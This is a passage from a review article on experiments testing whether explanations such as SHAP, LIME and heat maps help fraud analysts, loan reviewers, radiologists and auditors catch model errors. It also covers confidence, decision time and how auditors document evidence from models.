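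Both versions of the paper give α as −3. With that value, the printed formula would count every missed fraud as a gain, and the example would come out at −5.5%. The minus sign makes sense when calculating revenue, because a missed fraud subtracts $300, but the formula adds up losses, so α should be +3. The mistake seems to affect only the notation. Amarasinghe and colleagues report a PDR of 8.9% for the score-only condition, and if all orders were the same size, that condition's error rates would give about 9.1% with +3 and −4.3% with −3.

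With these weights, a missed fraud costs 3.75 times as much as a legitimate order of the same value blocked by mistake, so it pays to block any order with more than about a 21% chance of being fraudulent. An analyst who blocks ten $100 orders, three of them fraudulent, saves the retailer $900 at a cost of $560, even though seven of the ten decisions count as errors. If all orders were the same size, approving everything would give a PDR of roughly 13%, which is worse than the analysts' result in every condition.

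Accuracy rose by almost six points when the analysts could see the score, but PDR fell only from 9.5% to 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the score, the analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught hardly any more fraud.

LIME had the highest accuracy and the worst PDR. If all orders were the same size, its error rates would give a PDR of about 9.7%. The actual PDR was 11.6%, so the analysts must have made their mistakes on larger orders. Because PDR depends on order size, it is more relevant to the retailer than accuracy, but a few large orders can change it substantially, which makes it noisier in a sample of 500.

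The researchers recalculated PDR with other weights, including missed-fraud costs from one to six times the order's value, and found no significant difference between conditions with any combination. The original weights therefore do not explain the lack of a benefit.

### The effect on decision time

The clearest effect of the explanations was to slow analysts down. SHAP added about 16 seconds per payment and TreeInterpreter about 14, and both differences remained significant after the researchers controlled for the analyst and the value of the payment. LIME added about six seconds, which could be due to chance. At these speeds, an analyst can review about 70 payments an hour with only the score and 53 with SHAP.

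The average decision time was 16 seconds longer with SHAP than with the score alone, partly because of how the researchers measured it. They assumed that a senior analyst would always reach the right answer on an escalated payment, and they added ten minutes to the decision time for each one. Escalations therefore account for about 13 seconds of the average in the score-only condition (2.2% of 600 seconds) and 19 seconds in the SHAP condition. Six of the 16 extra seconds come from roughly five more escalations among 500 payments, and the other ten come from slower review.

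| Condition | Average with penalty | Average without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Details only | 79.2 s | 43.8 s |
| Score only | 51.3 s | 38.1 s |
| SHAP | 67.3 s | 48.1 s |
| LIME | 57.7 s | 42.1 s |
| Random inputs | 56.3 s | 49.1 s |
| Irrelevant facts | 62.2 s | 52.6 s |

Without the penalty, the analysts were slower with either placebo than with SHAP. They seem to have spent the extra time reading the added panel, whether or not it was useful. Removing the penalty also reduces the time saved by the score itself from 28 seconds to about six, because most of that saving came from fewer escalations.

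The slowdown might be smaller in daily use. According to an appendix in Amarasinghe and colleagues' longer 2022 version, at least some of the analysts checked the values in the explanations more carefully than they might have at work. In the first experiment, SHAP added only about one second.

### Surer, but no better

After each decision, the analysts rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They gave the top rating, "I'm sure", to 12% of decisions with only the payment details, 24% with the score, 27% with SHAP, 33% with TreeInterpreter and 36% with LIME. The increases for LIME and TreeInterpreter were statistically significant. The published version describes the increase for explanations in general as more than 10 points, which is true of LIME but far too high for SHAP.

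The analysts also rated their information more highly when they had an explanation. They gave it a 4 or 5 out of 5 for 54% of payments with the model's score alone, 64% with SHAP and 68% with LIME.

The placebo explanations did not have this effect. With them, analysts were about as confident as with the score alone, and they rated the information as worse than when they saw only the payment details, even though those details were still on the screen. The analysts could evidently tell a sensible explanation from a senseless one, but they were about as accurate with either, so a firm that chose between the two based on analysts' ratings would gain little in performance.

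The analysts' decisions also didn't match their reported confidence. They escalated 1.2% of payments with random inputs and 3.2% with SHAP, even though they reported less confidence with the random inputs. The order of the conditions may partly explain this, because SHAP was the first kind of explanation they saw and the placebos were the last.

### How much the null result rules out

A small study can miss a real benefit, but the second experiment measured SHAP's effect on overall accuracy reasonably precisely. Its results are compatible with SHAP lowering accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points or raising it by up to about 4.5. In the first experiment, the analysts caught 6 points more of the frauds with SHAP than with the score alone, and blocked nearly 8 points fewer of the legitimate payments. In a queue with 15% fraud, those changes would raise accuracy by about 7 points. The second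 experiment makes a benefit of that size unlikely.

The evidence on catching fraud is far weaker. Each condition had only about 75 frauds. The analysts caught roughly 37 (49.3%) with the score alone and 29 (38.4%) with SHAP, but chance would produce a difference this large about one time in six. The true effect could be anything from a 27-point fall to a 5-point rise. The researchers would have needed about 320 frauds in each condition, and so more than 2,000 payments, to have an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point fall. A fall of that size would matter a great deal to a retailer that loses three times the value of every fraud it misses.

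The analysts caught less fraud in all five conditions that put something in the extra panel. They caught the least, 29.9%, when the panel showed irrelevant facts. A drop as large as the one with irrelevant facts would arise by chance about one time in 80, but it is the largest of five comparisons, so it is weaker evidence than that figure suggests. The extra panel may have distracted the analysts from the payment itself.

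The order of the conditions may also have affected the results. With only three analysts, the researchers could not put different people in different conditions. They assigned payments to conditions at random, but every analyst went through the stages in the same order. The analysts approved 80.8% of payments with the score alone, 83.1% with SHAP and about 86% with the two placebos at the end. They may have become readier to approve as the experiment went on, whatever was on the screen. Because the score-only condition came before every explanation, such a drift could make explanations look less helpful for catching fraud than they are. Practice, however, would have favoured the later conditions.

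The researchers used statistical models to check that no single analyst was driving the results, but three people cannot represent fraud analysts in general. The three also used the explanations differently. In interviews after the experiment, one said that explanations could point to parts of the data worth a closer look. Another gave up on explanations that made no sense and so worked faster, while the third read and double-checked them carefully. All three had experience of the work, so the study can't show whether a trainee would benefit more. The analysts also had only a short time with each kind of explanation, without the feedback on their mistakes that they would normally get at work.

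Neither experiment measured error detection in the strict sense. For payments in the middle band, the model gives only a score and the analyst decides, so there is no wrong recommendation to override. The closest equivalent is the share of frauds caught, which is the least certain figure in the second experiment.

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019) had earlier found a firmer null result in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, though they tested students on census records instead of analysts on payments. The 102 students judged whether a model was right to predict that certain people earned more than $50,000 a year. They saw ten cases twice, first with the model's score and then with a SHAP chart added. They were right 59% of the time without the chart and 61% with it.

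The researchers then ran an equivalence test to check whether the data were precise enough to rule out any difference larger than a chosen size, in this case 5 points in either direction, and the result passed. The accuracy figures for SHAP in the second fraud experiment would pass the same test at the conventional 5% level, but the figures for frauds caught would fail it by a wide margin.

In a second experiment, Weerts and colleagues asked 57 people, mostly graduate students in computing, to judge predictions about school pupils' maths results and write down their reasons. Again they found no significant difference in accuracy, but the charts changed what people paid attention to. For one pupil, the SHAP chart showed a large contribution from the number of absences. Eleven of the 29 people who saw the chart mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. A fraud analyst whose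 attention shifts in this way might notice a warning sign or overlook one that the model had missed.

### Eight versions of SHAP

A later study from Feedzai and the University of Porto avoided some of these weaknesses. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 decisions from 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts. They varied the explanations at random and included cases without any. Participants saw the model's score and, in cases with an explanation, a bar chart of the four largest contributions to the score and short sentences based on them. They then judged whether the case was a risk.

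The researchers compared eight versions of SHAP, which differ in what they substitute for a missing input. The table gives odds ratios, where 1 means no difference. The ratios for accuracy and confidence compare each version with no explanation, and those for clarity compare it with the average explanation. If people were right 80% of the time without an explanation, an odds ratio of 1.5 would mean they were right about 86% of the time with one.

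| Substitute for a missing input | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values from similar cases | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 |
| The average value | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 |
| Values from cases with chosen predictions | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| Zero | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 |
| Each input drawn separately from the data | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 |
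| Inputs drawn together from the data | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| Any value within a set range | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 |

None of the eight estimated effects on accuracy was statistically significant. Each estimate is imprecise, and for the first version in the table, the data are compatible with accuracy falling from 80% to 73% or rising to 85%. If SHAP charts generally helped, most of the estimates should still be above 1, but four were above and four below.

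All eight estimates for confidence were above 1, and the first three versions in the table raised confidence substantially. People found the charts clearest when the software sampled each missing input separately, so a clear chart may be based on unrealistic cases that result from ignoring correlations between inputs.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that higher confidence without higher accuracy could lead to automation bias, but they did not test this directly. Participants were much less accurate when the model's score was far from the truth. Relying too heavily on the score could explain this, but such cases may also be harder for anyone to judge. The analysis does not show whether explanations made the problem worse.

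The study is also less specific to fraud than the two earlier ones, because only one of its five data sets concerned payments. The others covered credit, income and the health of pregnant women. The professional analysts were about as accurate as everyone else, but there were only five of them, so that comparison is uncertain.

### Money-laundering alerts at a bank

Banks have begun to use such explanations daily. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that OCBC, a bank in Singapore, uses to find money mules, people whose accounts receive the proceeds of fraud and pass them on. A gradient-boosted model scores 20,000 to 30,000 cases a week, but analysts can investigate only about 100 of them. SHAP finds the ten inputs that contributed most to each alert, and a language model turns them into a written summary.

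Under the bank's old rules, analysts confirmed 61% of 211 alerts a month as mules. With the new system they confirmed 89% of 302, so the number of confirmed mules roughly doubled, from about 129 to 269 a month. The analysts said the summaries made alerts less tiring to review than SHAP charts did.

These figures are impressive for the system as a whole, but they can't be used to judge the explanations, because the bank introduced the model and the summaries together, without a score-only condition. The measure is also somewhat circular, because the analysts who confirm the alerts have just read a summary of why the account looks suspicious. A persuasive summary could raise the confirmation rate even if it led analysts to confirm alerts about innocent customers, and the bank also trains the model on their decisions. Police seizure orders, which the bank already uses as training labels, would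 be a more independent check. The bank could withhold the summary from a random half of its alerts and compare how often analysts' decisions agreed with later orders in each half.

An AI system can give a fluent explanation for a wrong decision. *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026) tested an AI agent that gathered further evidence on suspicious transactions and wrote a rationale for its decision. When the agent disagreed with the original fraud model, the agent was usually wrong. The study did not involve human analysts, so it does not show whether they would have spotted the agent's mistakes.

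Other recent work does not measure analysts' decisions. Gonzalez, Amo and Smith (2026), in *The Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in AI-Assisted Accounting Fraud Detection*, designed an experiment that varies a model's accuracy and whether it comes with an explanation, but the outcome is trust. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of fraud in instant payments, had to assume how well analysts perform. Its simulated analysts refuse 55% of payments that a fraudster has tricked the customer into making, 85% of those from hijacked accounts, and 3% of the legitimate payments they review. It sets the typical review at six minutes, a figure for which its developers found no public source. The retailer's analysts, with only the score to help them, caught 49% of frauds, blocked 12% of legitimate payments and took less than a minute per review. The payments and the frauds were different, so neither set of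 figures can be used to correct the other.

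## Whether reviewers of loans and investments catch the model's errors

An explanation can help a loan officer catch a wrong prediction by exposing a bad reason for it. Suppose a chart shows that a model predicts default mainly because the applicant recently changed address, and the officer knows that the applicant moved to start a better-paid job. The officer then has grounds to override the model. But a tidy list of reasons can also make any prediction look well founded, even a wrong one.

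Researchers have to count decisions on right and wrong predictions separately to tell whether charts expose the model's bad reasons or only persuade people to agree. Charts that expose bad reasons should lead people to follow fewer wrong predictions without following fewer right ones, while charts that only persuade should lead them to follow more of both. The gap between the share of right predictions people follow and the share of wrong ones measures how well they distinguish the two. Someone who follows 80% of right predictions and 50% of wrong ones has a gap of 30 points. If a chart raises those figures to 90% and 60%, the gap is still 30 points, so the person agrees with the model more often but is no better at spotting its errors.

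The fraud experiments could not measure this gap, but experiments on investing and valuing assets usually give people a definite prediction to accept or reject.

### An investment game with LIME charts

In *Expl(AI)ned* (2021), Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz studied how LIME charts influence people deciding whether to trust strangers with money. The supplement to their 2023 journal article, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*, gives the procedure for an experiment with 607 people recruited online.

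Each round pairs an investor with a borrower, and both start with 10 units of money. The investor either keeps the 10 units or gives them all to the borrower, who then decides whether to repay.

| Investor | Borrower | Investor ends with | Borrower ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the money | No decision | 10 | 10 |
| Invests | Repays | 20 | 20 |
| Invests | Does not repay | 0 | 30 |

An investor who wants the highest average payoff should invest whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study what they would do if someone invested in them. Investors saw ten facts about each borrower, including five personality scores, patience, competitiveness and gender. A gradient-boosted model predicted repayment from the same ten facts and was right about 70% of the time.

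Participants first made ten decisions alone, then 20 about other borrowers with the model's predictions, and then decided again on the original ten borrowers without the predictions. In the middle stage, 301 people also saw a LIME chart, with green bars for facts that pointed towards repayment and red bars for facts that pointed against it. The other 306 saw the same predictions without a chart. Participants did not learn between rounds how their investments had turned out.

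In the 2021 paper, which used the same game, people who saw the charts changed how much weight they gave each fact, in line with the weights in the charts. They also revised their beliefs about which facts matter for repayment, but more readily when the charts agreed with what they already thought, which Bauer and colleagues interpret as confirmation bias. How much their beliefs changed also depended on how accurate they thought the model was.

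A bias like this can strengthen a belief even when the evidence is balanced. For example, a loan officer who suspects that frequent job changes are a bad sign might see ten charts that support this belief and ten that contradict it. If each supporting chart strengthens the belief by two points and each contradicting chart weakens it by one, the officer ends up ten points more confident.

Adopting the model's weights could still be useful, since weights learned from thousands of loans may reflect patterns that an officer has missed. But if a model gives too much weight to youth and an officer learns from its charts to do the same, both will refuse the same creditworthy 22-year-old, and the officer won't catch the error. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, interprets the 2023 article as evidence that explanations can bias people's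 decisions in this way and so lower their performance.

The game resembles lending only loosely. It used personality scores, which Bauer and colleagues chose partly because participants would have few strong beliefs about them, whereas a credit file contains debts and repayment records. Loan officers have firm views about debt and missed payments, so confirmation bias has more beliefs to reinforce, although their experience might also help them recognise a bad reason.

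Bauer and colleagues also warn that charts could reinforce stereotypes, and they suggest keeping sensitive personal information out of explanations. But in Kaufman and colleagues' experiments with a biased loan model, people noticed the bias because the charts showed that the applicant's sex had affected the prediction. If a lender left sex out of the charts, the model would still be biased, but the bias would be harder to see.

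### Valuing used cars

In two experiments from 2026, people judged the prices of used cars. Neither experiment involved lending or investment, but valuing an asset from a few facts is similar to some financial work. Both experiments recorded whether the advice was right.

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people in Germany and Austria, all with some experience of buying or assessing used cars, decided whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable or too high. Three car experts had set the correct answers. GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model, gave advice that was right for 75% of the cars. Some participants saw only its overall recommendation. Others also saw a written explanation, its separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications, or all of these.

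Participants who saw only the overall recommendation followed right advice 67.8% of the time and overrode wrong advice 43.8% of the time. With the separate recommendations and the written explanations, participants followed right advice 77.4% of the time but overrode wrong advice only 35.4% of the time. The paper reports that the rate of following right advice differed significantly across the four displays, but the rate of overriding wrong advice did not (p = 0.218). However, the separate recommendations on their own significantly reduced how often participants overrode wrong advice, from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.040).

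The richest display therefore made people more likely to follow the model's advice, whether it was right or wrong. The gap between how often they followed right and wrong advice was 11.6 percentage points with the plain recommendation and 12.8 with the richest display. For each point they gained in following right advice, they lost 0.88 points in overriding wrong advice, compared with the one point they would have lost if agreement had risen equally for both.

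They still made correct decisions more often, 66.9% of the time compared with 61.8%, because most of the advice was right. By the accuracy formula, the same change in behaviour would raise accuracy whenever the model is right in more than about 47% of cases. Accepting every recommendation would have made participants right 75% of the time, which is better than they did even with the richest display.

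Much of the extra agreement came from cars where the photographs and the specifications had led the model to the same conclusion. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the model's advice was equally accurate whether or not the two sources agreed. But when people could see that the sources agreed, they overrode wrong advice only 25.0% of the time, down from 37.5%. Seeing that the sources disagreed hardly changed people's behaviour.

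A chart of feature contributions could have a similar effect. If an applicant's debt ratio, monthly interest payments and credit-card balance all have red bars, a loan officer may count three separate reasons to refuse. All three may reflect the same debt, in which case the second and third add very little to the first.

In *Unveiling the hidden layer*, Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues had 200 people judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more or less than $15,000, first alone and then with a model's recommendation. About half the participants also saw a SHAP chart. The model was normally 98% accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that it was right only 50% of the time.

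Over the 12 cars, participants switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.00 times on average, and from a wrong answer to a right one 0.60 times. The advice made their answers less accurate overall, which is unsurprising when there are two options and the model is no more accurate than chance.

Matschak and colleagues were mainly interested in how transparent people thought the model was. Their statistical model splits the relationship between perceived transparency and harmful switches into three parts:

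- With trust and responsibility held constant, people who found the model more transparent made fewer harmful switches (−0.255).
- People who found it more transparent also thought it more competent, and those who thought it competent made more harmful switches (+0.211).
- They also held the model more responsible for the outcome, which again went with more harmful switches (+0.217).

The total is +0.173, so on balance people who found the model more transparent were more likely to follow it when it was wrong. This fits the idea that an explanation both helps people notice errors and persuades them to follow the model, and that the persuasive effect is stronger.

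The evidence that the charts themselves caused harm is weaker. The researchers assigned the charts at random but measured people's feelings about the model in a questionnaire after the task. Someone who had followed the model several times might have called it competent to justify having done so. The correlation between seeing a chart and making harmful switches was only 0.105, or about 0.3 extra harmful switches per person over 12 cars. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about one time in seven.

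Other recent experiments also found that explanations changed people's attitudes or reliance more than their accuracy. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants became much more accurate after seeing an AI prediction, but then seeing an explanation of it didn't improve their accuracy further. The explanation did raise their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81, and there was no significant evidence that its effect depended on whether the prediction was right.

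*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) varied how persuasive the explanations were. People who saw only the predictions followed accurate ones more often than inaccurate ones. Written explanations increased reliance on the AI but not accuracy. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral explanations or none.

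### Good reasons for a wrong answer

In most experiments, the same model produces both the prediction and the explanation, so it is hard to tell which one people are responding to. Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, varied the two separately. Their participants identified birds from photographs, a task unrelated to finance, but the design directly tests whether a coherent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

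The 136 participants named the species in each of 12 photographs, saw an AI's answer with an explanation, and then answered again. The AI was wrong about half the birds. The explanation was a written description for some participants and three photographs of supposedly similar birds for others. It fitted the AI's answer in only half the cases; in the rest, the description contained a factual error or at least two of the three photographs showed a different species.

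Eighty-three participants qualified as experts on a short test. The clearest result came from the experts who saw photographs. When they had been right at first and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer 57% of the time if the photographs did not match the AI's answer, but only 29% of the time if the photographs did match. Three matching pictures of the wrong bird were evidently convincing, while mismatched pictures made the experts suspect an error. Written descriptions did not mislead the experts in this way.

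Like the matching photographs, credit charts nearly always look consistent with the prediction, because SHAP's baseline and contributions add up to the prediction even when it is wrong. To catch an error, a loan officer has to notice something subtler, such as a large contribution from an input that should not matter.

Noticing a model's errors requires knowledge of the subject. In the bird experiment, experts working with the AI did better than the AI alone, while non-experts at best roughly matched it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants who knew more about cars were more likely to override wrong advice. Professional loan officers might therefore catch more errors than these volunteers did. But knowledge can help people override a model even when the chart doesn't help them, and the professional fraud analysts were no more accurate with a chart than with the score alone.

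### Heat maps in a factory and in radiology

The best evidence for visual explanations comes from outside finance. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) tested heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that matter most to a model's prediction.

At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers inspected images of 200 circuit boards, 28 of them defective. Every worker saw an image of a faultless board and a quality score from the model. Some workers, chosen at random, also saw a heat map that highlighted where the defect seemed to be. In a second experiment, 113 radiologists in the United States looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, again with or without a heat map.

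Heat maps raised accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3% in the factory and from 79.1% to 83.8% among the radiologists. These figures give equal weight to faulty and faultless cases, so someone who approved everything would score 50%. Neither group took longer with the heat maps, but SHAP charts slowed the fraud analysts. The two groups differ greatly when their decisions are split by whether the model was right, and the radiologists' pattern is similar to the car buyers'.

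| Task | What the explanation added | Followed right predictions | Followed wrong predictions | Gap between the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit boards | Heat map | 93.5% → 98.6% | 13.6% → 3.1% | 79.9 → 95.5 points |
| Chest X-rays | Heat map | 72.4% → 82.1% | 42.3% → 49.2% | 30.1 → 32.9 points |
| Used-car prices | Separate recommendations and written reasons | 67.8% → 77.4% | 56.2% → 64.6% | 11.6 → 12.8 points |

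The factory workers followed more of the model's right predictions and fewer of its wrong ones, which is what firms hope explanations will achieve. The radiologists followed more of both. They found 90.4% of lesions both with and without heat maps, but the heat maps raised the share of lesion-free X-rays they correctly cleared from 68% to about 77%. Fewer false alarms would spare patients unnecessary scans, but this benefit doesn't mean that the radiologists became better at catching the model's errors.

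The model's published accuracy implies that it was wrong about only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays, so one or two unusual images could have shifted the figures for wrong predictions considerably. The fall in the radiologists' error detection, from 57.7% to 50.8%, could be due to chance. The improvement in the factory was statistically significant across workers, but it might also have been different with a different five errors.

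*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports a different benefit of explanations. In two experiments, experts could make a prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of how the AI generally made its predictions judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively. A bank that lets its officers choose which applications to leave to a model might see a similar gain. But choosing which cases to delegate is a different skill from spotting that a particular prediction is wrong.

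### What a reviewer can check

Whether the reviewer can check the explanation may account for the contrast between circuit boards and loans. A heat map shows a factory worker one spot on the board, and the worker compares it with the reference image to see whether a component is missing. If nothing is wrong there, the model has probably raised a false alarm. The check takes seconds, and its result does not depend on the model.

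Now suppose a chart tells a loan officer that a missed payment added 12 points to an applicant's risk of default. The officer might want to check three things:

- Whether the applicant missed the payment. The file or a phone call can settle this.
- Whether a missed payment should count for 12 points. The officer would need data on thousands of similar borrowers.
- Whether this applicant will default. Nobody will know for months or years.

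The officer can confirm the fact that the chart highlights, but this does not show that the prediction is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* explains its results similarly, drawing on Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld's argument that explanations help when they let people verify an answer. The explanations of car prices described how the model reached its advice but added no new evidence about the car.

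If this is correct, charts should be better at revealing errors in the data than errors in how the model weighs the data. Suppose a clerk enters an applicant's monthly income of €3,000 as annual income. The model predicts default, and the chart shows a large contribution from low income. An officer who checks the payslip will find the mistake. The payslip won't reveal the error if the income is correct but the model gives it too much weight. The experiments on investing and car prices did not separate these two kinds of error.

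Senoner and colleagues also repeated the factory task with people recruited online who had no experience inspecting circuit boards. Heat maps raised their accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for factory workers. Since the novices had little knowledge to check the model's reasoning against, the heat maps probably work by showing people where to look.

The X-rays complicate the argument, because a heat map highlights part of an X-ray just as it highlights part of a board. The results may differ because a radiologist can look at the right place and still not know whether a faint shadow is a lesion, and the radiologists had no image of the same lungs in a healthy state for comparison. A reviewer therefore needs to be able to recognise an error as well as be shown where to look. Spitzer and colleagues' photographs were just as easy to look at, but they misled experts when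 they consistently showed the wrong bird.

A heat map also helps with some errors more than others. If the model flags a defect that isn't there, the worker can inspect the highlighted spot. But if the model misses a defect, the heat map may highlight nothing, or the wrong place, and the worker has to search the rest of the board unaided. A lender's most expensive mistakes can be of this second kind. When a model approves a borrower because it missed a warning sign, a chart of the reasons for approval will not show that sign.

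The factory's heat maps also measured something different from a feature-contribution chart, which might show that an applicant's income contributed nine points. The heat maps marked where a board differed from a faultless one, so they came close to marking the defect itself. The nearest equivalent in lending would be a display that marks the line in a bank statement that contradicts the applicant's stated income.

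The argument is an inference from comparing very different experiments. The circuit boards were easier to check, but the model used on them was also more accurate, and workers were already overriding 86.4% of its errors without heat maps. To test whether ease of checking made the difference, researchers would have to keep the task and the model the same and vary only whether people could verify the model's reasons.

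### Averages over many experiments

Haag's meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles, all on tasks with right and wrong answers. People performed 0.09 standard deviations better with an AI prediction and an explanation than with the prediction alone (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). In the used-car experiment, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points of accuracy, so an effect of 0.09 would be about one extra correct decision in 100.

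Even that may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as poorly documented randomisation or selective reporting, and found that those at higher risk reported larger effects.

| Risk of bias | Effect of adding an explanation (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 |
| High | 0.28 |

People with both a prediction and an explanation did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help. Most of that advantage seems to come from the prediction. Explanations that showed feature contributions had an average effect of 0.11 over the prediction alone, while counterfactuals and similar examples had no significant effect. However, the differences between these types of explanation could easily be due to chance.

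In Haag's data, a few unusual results accounted for most of the variation between studies, and removing them barely changed the average. Large effects like the one in the factory therefore look like exceptions.

Haag's analysis also measures only the share of correct decisions, which can rise simply because people agree more often with a good model. One would therefore expect a small average gain if explanations mostly persuade people to agree, so such a gain does not show that people catch more errors.

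Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier combined nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. According to Haag, they too found only a small benefit, which was not statistically significant.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, suggest that these experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed 74 studies to test whether people working with an AI did better than the better of the two alone. This is a stricter test than Haag's, and a negative result does not mean that people did worse with explanations than they would have with the prediction alone.

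When people had explanations but no feedback on whether their decisions were right, they fell short of that standard by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both, they exceeded it by 0.30 (uncertainty range −0.18 to 0.48). Feedback made no clear difference in studies without explanations. People may need to see which explanations tend to accompany a model's mistakes before they can use a chart to find those mistakes.

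The comparison is only suggestive. Only ten of the 74 studies gave feedback in any condition, and none randomly assigned who received it, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. Berger and colleagues also note that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable.

In lending, feedback on a decision is usually both late and hard to interpret. A borrower may default years after the decision, when the loan officer no longer remembers the chart, and the cause may be an illness or job loss that no one could have predicted. If the officer refuses the loan, there is no feedback.

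## How auditors respond to charts and to opaque models

Auditors get even less feedback than loan officers. They may have moved to another client by the time a company's estimate of future warranty claims proves wrong, and a false ledger entry they miss may never be discovered. Other people must therefore judge an audit largely by how the auditor gathered and weighed the evidence.

### Weighing, documenting and defending a figure

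Suppose a manufacturer estimates that it will owe customers $10 million in warranty repairs. American standards give the auditor three ways to test this figure, which Holmstrom (2021) describes in *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*:

- check management's method and assumptions
- look at what happened after the year-end, such as the claims that customers have since made
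- develop an "independent expectation", a separate estimate that uses at least some of the auditor's own methods, data or assumptions.

Auditors usually check management's method, and inspections and research have found that they often rely too heavily on management's evidence when doing so. A model can make it easier to produce an independent expectation. If management's estimate is $10 million and the model's is $14 million, the auditor has to decide how far to trust the model's estimate over management's, and whether to propose an adjustment that management may resist.

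According to *Psychophysiological Responses to Data Visualization and Visualization Effects on Auditors' Judgments*, the American standard on audit evidence, AS 1105, requires auditors to consider evidence that contradicts management as well as evidence that supports it. They must also consider how reliable each source is and how a conflict between sources affects the rest of the audit.

The auditor must then write the judgement down. ISA 230, the international standard on audit documentation, requires a record of the work done, the evidence obtained and the conclusions reached. An experienced auditor with no previous connection to the audit must be able to understand it. "The model flagged this entry" would be a poor record by that test. Müller, Schreyer and colleagues (2022) add in *RESHAPE* that supervisors expect auditors to be able to reproduce their analytical procedures. An explanation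 that changes each time the software runs, as LIME's can, would be hard to defend to an inspector.

Reviewers may also react to things that have little to do with the quality of the evidence. In an interview with the Journal of Accountancy, the researcher Emett discussed experiments in which reviewers judged analytics-based audit work by how much effort they thought it had taken. An auditor who gets a sound answer from a model in minutes could therefore have more trouble defending it than one who spent a week on spreadsheets. The researchers also tested a remedy that made reviewers rely less on perceived effort.

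False alarms are another obstacle. Lösse (2025) explains in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Financial Statement Fraud Detection* that they are costly because a complex model usually does not show why it flagged a company, so the auditor has to search for the reason by hand. Older models, such as the M-Score, a regression on eight ratios from a company's accounts, were easier to follow. In 1998, American students used the M-Score to identify possible manipulation at Enron, three years before the energy company collapsed.

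### How to explain an unusual ledger entry

A company's ledger can contain hundreds of thousands of entries, and auditors rarely have a list of past frauds from which a model could learn. In *Detection of Anomalies in Large Scale Accounting Data using Deep Autoencoder Networks*, Schreyer, Sattarov and colleagues (2017) used an autoencoder, which does not need such a list. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses each entry into a few numbers and then rebuilds the entry from them. Because those numbers can hold so little information, the network has to learn the ledger's common patterns, and it rebuilds routine entries more accurately than unusual ones. The software flags entries whose reconstruction error, the difference between the original and rebuilt versions, exceeds a chosen threshold.

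Müller and colleagues wanted to show auditors which parts of an entry had caused a large error. This is difficult partly because the network's inputs differ from the fields an auditor sees. Most ledger fields contain categories, such as an account or a document type, and the software gives each category its own column, with a 1 in the column that applies and a 0 in the others. In one of their data sets, nine fields became 704 columns. The network compressed these to three numbers, then rebuilt the columns from those numbers.

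In an invented example, a company has only three accounts: sales, travel and payroll. Someone posts an entry to payroll, so the three columns read 0, 0, 1. The rest of the entry looks like a sale, and the network rebuilds the columns as 0.90, 0.05, 0.05. With squared differences as the measure, the error for the account field is:

0.90² + 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.9025 ≈ 1.7

Müller and colleagues use a logarithmic measure instead, but it also grows as the rebuilt values move away from the real ones.

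SHAP divides a single number among a model's inputs, but an autoencoder produces hundreds of numbers, so someone has to decide which one to explain. In *Explaining Anomalies Detected by Autoencoders Using SHAP*, Antwarg, Miller and colleagues (2019) explained individual columns, and the experts who saw their explanations gave positive feedback. Müller and colleagues call this method A-SHAP and compare it with LossSHAP, which explains the error of the whole entry, and with their own method, RESHAPE.

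| Method | Number that SHAP divides | Drawback or benefit for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| LossSHAP | The total error of the entry | One list, with too little detail about individual fields |
| A-SHAP | The rebuilt value of one column | Many separate lists, which are hard to combine |
| RESHAPE | The error of one ledger field | One list for each of the worst-rebuilt fields |

RESHAPE first adds up the errors of all the columns that belong to a field, as in the payroll example, and ranks the fields by their totals. It then runs SHAP on the error of each field near the top to estimate how much every field in the entry raised or lowered that error. Finally, it presents a table that separates the fields that raised the error from those that lowered it.

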